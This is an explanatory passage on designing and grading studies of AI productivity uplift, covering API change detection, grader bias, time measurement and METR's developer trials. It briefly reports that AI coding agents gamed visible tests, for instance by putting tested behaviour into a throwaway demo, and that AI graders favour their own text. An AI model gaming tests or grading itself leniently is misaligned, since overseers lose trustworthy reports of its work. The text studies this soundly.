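A newer test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then make it start with the same token nearly every time. In experiments on nine small open models, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method did so 61% of the time at a similar cost.

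The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case, the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one, which its public log directly confirmed.

A substitute that answers only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that counts replies the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. In simulations where services secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, the test used 200 requests and detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Two earlier tests detected none in the settings where the researchers compared them. The new test wrongly flagged services that used only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. However, in one setting it never detected an older version of the advertised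 model. It also needs the advertised model's parameters, so it can't check closed models.

All these tests can miss changes that affect only participants. A researcher's requests may go to a different server from Maria's, and short test prompts sent straight to the model wouldn't have revealed the idle-session bug in Claude Code. The firm could also run a practice spreadsheet through the bookkeepers' own app every day, sometimes after a long break in the session, and compare the answers. This might still miss a problem, since Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce the faults its users reported.

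## How is the work graded without favouring either side?

Even if the arms stay comparable until the last session, the grading can favour one of them. The firm scores its bookkeepers by how many of the 40 planted mistakes they find. Someone with the assistant could ask it to list every cell that looks odd, hand in all 300 cells it lists, and score 38 without checking any. Someone without it could also flag 300 cells, but it would take much longer. The firm can prevent this by subtracting a point for each false alarm.

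### Outcomes that favour AI-assisted work

Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone. If the bookkeepers also write a report for the client, a grader may give a polished report more marks than a clumsy one with the same findings. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had rewritten, especially for clarity and excitement. Clearer writing is a benefit if clients will read the reports. The extra marks mislead the firm only if it wants to know whether its bookkeepers analyze the accounts better.

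Measuring speed has a similar problem. If people with AI finish in half the time but leave more errors, somebody has to fix those errors later, and the study doesn't count that time.

In programming studies, the usual loophole is a visible test. Code can pass one without solving the problem, as the fake fixes in Biolo and colleagues' pilot did. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes AI coding agents that had access to the tests while they built a software library. The agents put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing.

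Hidden tests can catch faulty code that passes the visible tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 repairs written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of automatically generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that when coding agents finished a stage of work with their own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests only 53% of the time. In an extreme case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a program scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. AI agents did all this work without human help, but a person who hands in an assistant's code as soon as the visible tests pass would probably have the same problem.

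### Rules to set before the grading starts

The firm can combine several scores into its primary outcome if it fixes both the outcome and the weights before it collects any data. In the business task from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third. Very short answers with no correct content got no marks for writing. The researchers also reported the two parts separately, so readers can see whether AI improved the content as well as the writing.

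Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to test the rubric (the scoring rules that both arms share) on sample work first and not to change it during the study. If researchers have to change it, they should report the results under both versions.

Before grading, someone should remove names, timestamps and file properties, which can reveal whether a report was AI-assisted. Graders should mark the reports in random order because they can become stricter or more lenient as they go. If they marked all the AI-assisted reports first and then became stricter, the firm would mistake the change for uplift. Having graders re-mark a few early reports at the end shows how much their standards have changed.

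### How closely do the graders agree?

Suppose two graders independently decide whether to accept 100 of the bookkeepers' explanations.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Grader A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each accepts 80% of the explanations, so they would often agree even if they decided at random:

chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

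Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. If each grader had accepted half the explanations, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

For marks on a scale, researchers often measure agreement between graders with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than between graders. Kelly and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 0.70. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a workplace experiment by Microsoft researchers, reported an ICC of 0.47 for its trained human graders.

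Random grading errors don't bias the uplift, but they make it harder to detect. If a parallel-group study needs 196 people with perfect grading, it needs 280 (196 / 0.70) with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.70, and 417 with an ICC of 0.47. Averaging two graders' marks would reduce the 417 to about 307.

High agreement doesn't prove that the grading is fair, however. Two graders who both overrate fluent prose can agree perfectly.

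### Can graders tell who had AI?

Removing names doesn't blind graders if they can tell from the writing whether the participant used AI. Most raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* guessed which text came from a model, though without much certainty. They pointed to uniform sentence lengths, repetitive vocabulary, punctuation and bullet lists. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 64% of the answers from people who used the assistant included AI text they had copied in full, so a grader would have had plenty of clues.

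Researchers can test this by asking graders to guess which arm each piece of work came from after they mark it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) used a similar method. All the writers had the same chatbot, but the researchers warned one group that detection software would check their text. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of documents, one from each group, and picked the document in each pair that they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's document 54% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

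If the firm's grader guesses which arm each of 100 reports came from, with half from each arm, random guessing would get 40 to 60 right about 96% of the time. A score of 70 would show that the grader can tell the arms apart, but not necessarily by style. If the assistant helps, a grader who assumes that the best reports came from people with AI will often be right. The firm should therefore ask graders for their reasons. "It found the hidden tax error" is much less worrying than "it's full of bullet points", because it is about the quality of the work rather than its style.

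Another test is to attach random labels to the same reports and see whether the marks change. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which labelling a text with a model's name shifted AI graders' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote it.

Researchers have a few options for limiting bias when graders can recognize AI-assisted work. The human graders in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* didn't know that some participants had AI, and the researchers told them not to mark down answers that looked too good. The firm could avoid prose by having bookkeepers fill in a form with the cell, the type of mistake and the correct value. It could also have someone rewrite all the reports in one style, but this would remove any real improvement in the writing.

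### Automatic tests and human graders

An automatic test applies the same rules to every submission, whether or not the person had AI. But it can reject good work and accept bad work. OpenAI explains that tests from real software projects often check for one particular change rather than accepting any correct solution. In an example from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a program crashes on certain invalid dates. A repair that returns what the user typed, as the program already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

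The same paper cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct work. Such tests could favour the AI arm if the assistant saw the project's original repair during training, because people using the assistant would be more likely to submit the one version that passes.

Human graders can notice problems that tests miss. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review AI-written code without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. Because reviewers sometimes reject good code, METR adjusted the results for how the maintainers judged the projects' original human-written repairs. According to The Decoder, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

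The choice of human graders can also change the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare human and AI-written passages. When the AI had only a prompt and no extra training on an author's books, the trained group strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The firm should choose graders who value what it values, such as its senior accountants or its clients.

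### Do AI graders prefer AI-written work?

AI models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but many tend to choose text written by AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five models in the final experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

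Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar preference using 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were widespread. They had models write new opening summaries of similar length, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measured differences in the writing, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in most of the larger models. The bias is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, so 82% means the model chose its own about 91% of the time. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

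A different model used as the grader may still favour AI-written work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 choices from *AI-AI Bias* to test whether models liked their own text more than other models did. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models mostly shared a preference for AI-written text. The five models are old, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI describes brands. Other studies he reviews found that models favour text from related models by 3 to 12 points, so a grader from another company may still help a little.

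The order of the texts also affected the choices. In the runs that recorded it, order decided a median of 40% of the items. Researchers who use AI to compare two texts should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

Style seems to matter less when the grader has facts to check. Pagan and colleagues had 11 AI models write cover letters for 500 job candidates and nine models grade them, in 414,000 evaluations. When the graders saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured model's letters 0.45 points above their average for the same candidates, on a 10-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage for any model fell to 0.12 points. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't show whether AI graders prefer AI writing to human writing, but it suggests that a detailed answer key could make them less sensitive to style.

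A preference for AI work isn't always a mistake, because the AI's work may be better. Comparisons with expert graders help to settle this:

- In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI grader gave teaching assistants' feedback lower marks than human raters did, and AI-written feedback higher marks. In an uplift study, both errors would exaggerate the benefit of AI.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI graders gave AI-written legal exam answers higher marks than the official examiners did. They broadly agreed about style but missed many legal errors.
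- In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its ratings correlated negatively with those of clinical specialists (−0.20).

#### Checking and correcting an AI grader

The usual way to check an AI grader is to have people mark a sample and calculate how well their marks correlate with the AI's. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* used GPT-5-mini to grade each answer ten times and averaged the results. Two students then marked a tenth of the answers, and their marks correlated with the AI's at above 0.9.

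But an AI grader's marks can correlate highly with human marks and still have a large bias. For example, a grader might match human marks exactly, except that it adds half a standard deviation to everything from the AI arm. If the true uplift is one standard deviation, the measured uplift would be 1.5, even though the grader's marks would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones.

Trying other AI graders can show how much the result depends on which model does the grading. In the same experiment, the estimated benefit of AI was somewhat larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat smaller with Gemini. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight models to mark essays from an education trial. All eight sets of marks showed that the teaching programme helped, but the estimated size of the benefit varied substantially. Comparing models won't reveal a bias they all share.

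Comparing the gap between AI and human marks in each arm is more useful. Farach and colleagues did this in their study of 388 employees at the clothing company Gap. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot, but some pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it while others worked as they liked. GPT-4o-mini marked their plans out of 22 and gave the pairs who followed the procedure 4.96 points less on average. Its marks correlated with length (0.65), and these pairs wrote 454 words on average, compared with 740 for the others. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.34 points, though longer plans may also have contained more good ideas.

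Across this task and a second one, the AI's marks were 4.9 points higher than those of human graders who didn't know which arm each document came from. This gap didn't differ significantly between the arms, and Farach and colleagues conclude that it didn't distort the comparison. But only 61 documents had complete marks from two people, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The AI's lenient marking also made the second task less informative, because 68% of the documents got full marks.

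Researchers can use human marks to correct the result as well as to check it. The table shows how this could work for the firm's reports, with marks out of 100.

| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader's average for all reports | 78 | 70 |
| AI mark minus human mark in a random sample | +6 | +1 |
| Corrected average | 72 | 69 |

The correction reduces the uplift from 8 points to 3. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the bias hides an improvement instead. An AI grader favours long feedback, so its scores don't show that a plain-writing feature helps. Blind human marks for 15 random items in each condition are enough to reverse the conclusion.

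Checking 15 reports per arm won't always be enough. If the differences between AI and human marks on the firm's reports have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correction alone would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 120 reports per arm. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human marks a study needs, and recommends using them in the final estimate rather than discarding them once the AI grader has passed its check.

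### Measuring time

People can misjudge whether AI made them faster, so the harness times them, and it has to separate active time from idle time. Maria's two-hour session might include 90 minutes of typing and reading, 20 minutes of waiting for the assistant and a 10-minute coffee break. If the firm counts the waiting as idle time, it leaves out time she lost by using the assistant. But counting all 20 minutes overstates that loss if she answers client emails while she waits. The firm should choose a rule in advance and report total time too.

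Software can't always show what participants are doing. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 31% of the control arm left the study's web page during the task, compared with 19% of the treatment arm. Some may have taken a break, and others probably opened a chatbot.

Researchers can measure how long people take to reach a fixed standard, so that no one gains speed by doing worse work. Farach and colleagues saved copies of each plan after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Among pairs who produced a plan, 69% of those who worked as they liked reached 70% of the maximum score, compared with 34% of those who followed the procedure.

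Some people won't finish within the 120-minute limit. If the firm drops them, it removes the slowest work, and if it records them as taking exactly 120 minutes, it understates the time they would need. Biolo and colleagues plan to avoid both problems by using survival analysis, which counts a timeout as "at least 120 minutes". Statisticians call these times censored. Medical researchers developed the method to study how long patients live.

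The same method can handle people who stop early for unrelated reasons. In this example, five bookkeepers start the same spreadsheet:

| Minutes | What happens | Working until then | Estimated share not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One finishes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 70 | One person's computer crashes | 4 | 80% |
| 80 | One finishes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 100 | One finishes | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
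| 120 | Time runs out for the last person | 1 | 27% |

This method, called a Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses the 70 minutes before the crash without guessing when that person would have finished. It assumes the person would have gone on to finish at the same rate as the others, which is reasonable after a crash but not when someone gave up because the work was too hard.

The assumption also fails for people who hand in wrong work. If someone copies a bad answer from the assistant and leaves after 30 minutes, censoring their time at 30 minutes implies that they would have solved the problem as often as those who kept working. The firm should count the problem as unsolved for the full 120 minutes.

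## What can be measured when people will not work without AI?

An uplift study needs people who will work without AI, and some now refuse. METR ran two randomized trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, AI made the developers slower. By the second, so many of them wanted to keep using AI that METR no longer trusted its estimate.

### The first trial

Becker and colleagues ran the first trial between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large projects, averaging over a million lines of code, and had contributed to them for about five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, each of which followed the same steps:

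1. The developer described a real task from their project, such as a bug to fix, that should take no more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and submitted the code for review.
5. They reported how long they had spent before and after the review.

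Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't pick easier ones for one condition. When they were allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In the recordings the researchers labelled by hand, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks that allowed it and used it on 3 of the 54 that didn't. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

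The researchers then fitted this equation to the times:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + chance

The variable AI is 1 for tasks where developers could use AI and 0 for the others, so b compares the two groups for tasks that the developers had expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1. The trial's result of +19% corresponds to b = 0.174, because e^0.174 = 1.19.

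The forecasts changed the estimate substantially. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but by chance they were also somewhat harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks.

METR (2026) gives the confidence interval for the 19% slowdown as 2% to 39%. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues allowed for the chance that they could have recruited different developers. Its lower end was already close to zero, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI didn't save these 16 people much time than that it slows down experienced developers in general.

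Developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and deliberately dropped another 24, mostly because the tasks were too hard or no longer relevant. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%, so the unfinished tasks probably don't explain the result.

Several features of the work may explain the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time with AI checking and cleaning up its output. The models are now nearly two years old and far weaker than current ones, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about developers today. The gap between the measured effect and the effect developers believed AI had may last longer.

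### Why did developers feel faster?

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| The trial's measurement | +19% |

The measurement came from the developers' own notes of how long each task took. They recorded longer times with AI, but still believed afterwards that it had saved them a fifth of their time. Noting how long a task took is fairly easy, but judging how long it would have taken in the other condition is much harder.

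Self-reported times could still be wrong, so Becker and colleagues compared them with the screen recordings. For tasks with both, the slowdown was 24% by self-reported time and 25% by the length of the recordings.

Nobody has fully explained the gap. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told IBM's magazine that the work "does not fully speak to" the question (Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*). Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which they could have mistaken for speed, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes another possible cause. Before the trial, this developer often looked at social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it finished.

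A trial can't settle whether one person is mistaken about being faster. The estimated speed-up for the same participant ranged from −200% to +40%, so this developer's impression of being faster might have been right. The gap of about 40 percentage points is an average over all 16 developers.

Developers misjudged AI's average effect but had some idea of which tasks it helped with more. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to cut the time by at least a third. Their ability to tell tasks apart matters once they can choose which tasks a researcher sees.

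### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They supplied over 800 tasks. The design was much the same, but METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

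| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before. Developers had by then started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task by themselves. But the change from slower to faster between the first two results may not reflect better tools, because both of the new intervals include zero and the ten people who came back may differ from the six who didn't. After the first trial, one developer had already said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

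METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown. The evidence is weak partly because the samples are small, and partly because four things that happened during the trial can distort the estimate at any sample size.

Some developers refused to join or dropped out because they didn't want to give up AI. They probably had higher expectations of how much AI would help them than the developers who stayed. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour makes their decisions harder to interpret, because a developer who would have gone without AI at the higher rate might not do it at the lower one. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay contributed.

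Among those who did join, 30% to 50% withheld tasks. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

Finally, some people no longer knew how to report their time, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Say a task takes an hour without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does other work for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task still takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer works on it for only 20 minutes, which is two thirds less. If some developers report the full hour and others report the 20 minutes, their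 average doesn't correspond to either figure.

#### How missing tasks shrink the effect

This invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. A developer has four tasks:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in familiar code | 2 | 2.5 |
| Add a small feature | 3 | 2.5 |
| Write tests | 5 | 3 |
| Build a new tool | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

AI reduces the total time for all four tasks by 50%. But the developer is unwilling to build the tool without AI, so they don't submit that task. The other three tasks take 10 hours without AI and 8 with it, so even a perfect trial of them would show a reduction of only 20%. That result is correct for those three tasks, and the coin flip is still fair for them. Researchers who checked whether the tasks were equally hard in both conditions would find nothing wrong.

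Unfinished tasks cause a different problem, because developers drop them after the coin flip. Suppose many developers submit the same four tasks, but nobody finishes the tool without AI. The completed tasks average 2.5 hours with AI and 3.3 hours without it, so the measured change is −25%. The two conditions contain different tasks, so the result is wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted.

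METR judges that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a minority can still change the result a lot. For example, if the new developers withheld a fifth of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI would have cut the time for that fifth by 75%, the change across all their work would be 0.8 × (−4%) + 0.2 × (−75%), or about −18% instead of −4%.

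This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. The first trial gives some support for that, as does an outside reanalysis of the second. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall.

METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, though some problems could bias the estimate the other way. Some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI, so the tasks they submitted may have favoured it more than their older work would have. Others said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote more of these with AI, the times understate its benefit.

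### Short trials with fixed tasks

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be hard to organize but extremely informative. It suggests, among other options, running shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months might give it up for a day.

Another approach is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can withhold the tasks where AI helps most. The drawback is that the researchers' task may not resemble people's real work. In one earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server. Few developers spend their days building such servers, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

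A fixed task is also new to every participant. In the first METR trial, AI slowed developers down most on familiar kinds of work, so a fixed task may make AI look more useful than it would be to an expert on their own project. Short trials add to this bias if they leave out long projects, where people build up knowledge that the AI lacks.

The control arm is expensive too. If researchers pay $150 an hour, the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would cost them $300 with AI and $3,000 without. If they set a four-hour time limit, nobody would finish without AI, so they would learn that AI saves at least half the time, but not that it saves 90%.

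Even people who agree to work without AI may not perform as they did before they started using it. Becker and colleagues note that developers' unaided skills may weaken as they rely on AI, which would make AI look more helpful. For example, a developer might have needed 60 minutes for a task before AI existed, but now need 80 without it and 40 with it. AI cuts the time by 50% compared with working unaided today, but by 33% compared with working before AI existed. An employer needs the first figure if the AI service might go down tomorrow. The second is closer to what AI has added, but no new trial can measure it directly because the developer's unaided skills have already changed.

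### Randomizing whole people

Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, because they would know from the start whether they could use AI. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

Such trials were easier to run when assistants were new. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports three workplace experiments with 4,867 developers in total. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to an assistant that suggested code completions, and this group finished about 26% more tasks. The gains varied between experiments and were larger for less experienced developers.

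Becker and colleagues warn that counting finished tasks can also overstate AI's effect on productivity, because AI can lead people to split the same work into smaller tasks. Their trial avoided this by defining each task before random assignment, but researchers can't easily do that when people choose their own work for months.

Randomizing people also takes more data. The second METR trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If 20% of the variation in task times lies between developers, the formula for assigning whole offices gives 1 + 13 × 0.20 = 3.6, so researchers would need 3.6 times as many tasks as if every task came from a different person. The factor may be smaller in practice, because differences between developers explained very little in the first trial once the researchers had adjusted for the forecasts. If the share were 5%, the factor would be about 1.7.

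#### Can researchers pay people to give up AI?

Paying people to work without AI might reduce the number of refusals. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month.

If researchers offered everyone 29% of their salary to work without AI, about half would still refuse, and these would be the people who value AI most. To get a representative group, the researchers would have to pay what the most reluctant people want, and a few respondents asked for more than their whole salary.

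The answers are also hypothetical. METR had Claude estimate the salaries from people's employers and locations. For a better test, METR suggests that a future survey ask people their price and then take away some respondents' AI for a month. Those who lost access would have had a reason to answer honestly, and their work during that month would provide the missing comparison.

### Estimating the missing times from transcripts

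If nobody will do the work without AI, researchers can estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR did this for seven of its staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. It divided the estimated time without AI by the time each person spent, and the resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o first shortened each transcript, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. GPT-5 was instructed to count failed attempts as zero and to leave out anything that existed only because of the AI, such as setting up agents or fixing their trivial bugs.

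METR compared the results with 34 estimates by staff. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. An error of that size is much larger than the effects in either developer trial. The staff estimates are also guesses about work that nobody did without AI, so even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the estimates were right.

The time spent working with AI is also uncertain. METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed a message. If someone types one prompt and then spends 40 minutes reading the agent's code, this method may count only 10 minutes of work, which makes AI look faster than it was. It can also overcount, because a message that takes five seconds to type counts as 10 minutes.

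Transcripts also have the opposite selection problem to the second trial, because they consist mostly of the kind of tasks the trial lost, those on which people expected AI to help. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, at four times the usual speed, and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the speedup over the whole day is 20 / 8 = 2.5 times, not 4.

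The method handles parallel work better than METR's trials did. If someone runs three agents during the same 10 minutes, METR counts the person's time once but includes the output of all three agents. The staff member with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 main agents at a time on average, compared with 1.5 or fewer for the others. This suggests that trials that treat tasks one by one may miss part of what AI can do, although the extra work people start in parallel may be less valuable.

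Counts of code need similar corrections, and the first trial can be used to estimate one. Kwa reports that the ten developers with usable data in both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, with a middle estimate of 1.83. If the same applied to Anthropic's contributors, their eightfold increase in code would shrink to a factor of 8 / 1.83 = 4.4 after correction, and his estimate of their productivity gain would fall from a factor of √8 = 2.8 to √4.4 = 2.1. This correction is possible because the trial had a control arm, but Kwa warns that newer models may write more or less verbose code than those of early 2025.

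### Asking people

Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved, which were too high in the first trial. METR's survey found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, which is a 67% cut in time. If respondents overestimated the cut by 40 percentage points, as the developers in the trial did, the real cut would be 27%, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Nobody knows whether 40 points is still the right correction, or whether it ever applied to other kinds of work.

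Respondents' recollections of 2025 are another reason for caution. They estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the first trial. The developers in that trial also thought AI was helping them, but their tasks were taking longer with it. The comparison is loose because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time.

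The wording also affected the answers. One question asked people how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should have answered about half to the second question, but the two sets of answers didn't match.

METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

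Keen users may also be more likely to answer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and contacts. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. If that is the reason, telling respondents about the trial might make their answers more accurate, or it might just lead them to repeat the trial's result.

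AI developers face the same difficulty with their own staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what they had reported a few months earlier.

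Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. This is compatible with the figure of 12, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power, but using one to estimate the other would be misleading. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

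### Simulating the control arm

Researchers could have language models play the people who work without AI, since models never refuse to take part, but this would not measure how well people work unaided. A model playing a bookkeeper without an assistant still has all the assistant's knowledge, so if it finds 36 of the 40 mistakes, that result shows what the AI can do alone. If the researchers tell it to perform like an average bookkeeper, its score is a guess at the number they wanted to measure, which is how many mistakes such a person would find.

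Simulating the people who do have AI is less circular but can still mislead, as the simulated patients did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Simulated users may describe their symptoms more completely than real users do, or accept good advice more readily, so a study that used them would probably overstate how well people do with AI.

Researchers could check a simulation against real people and then use it for similar tasks. But they would need recent results from people working without AI to check the control arm, and they would have to repeat the check whenever the tasks or the kind of participant changed. Until they have done that check, simulated participants are most useful for rehearsals. The firm could run 100 of them through its harness to find a broken timer or an ambiguous instruction before Maria starts.

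### Comparing one AI model with another

METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids refusals to work without AI by letting everyone use it. In this pilot from late November, all participants had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

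This design fixes several problems in the second developer trial. Participants can't withhold tasks, and they have much less reason to refuse or give up, because even the weaker model is useful. METR also measures the time people take to reach a given standard, and it counts only their active time, so they don't have to sit idle while an agent runs. That choice suits a study of researchers' productivity, but it leaves out any extra hours the model works alone, which matter if computing time is scarce.

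The result still applies to only one task, whose goal is easy to measure. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the newer model may help less with that.

The pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 are 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 are 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 are only 0.9 times as fast, then people with Fable 5 are about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers can multiply the two figures only if both comparisons use the same task, the same standard of performance and similar people.

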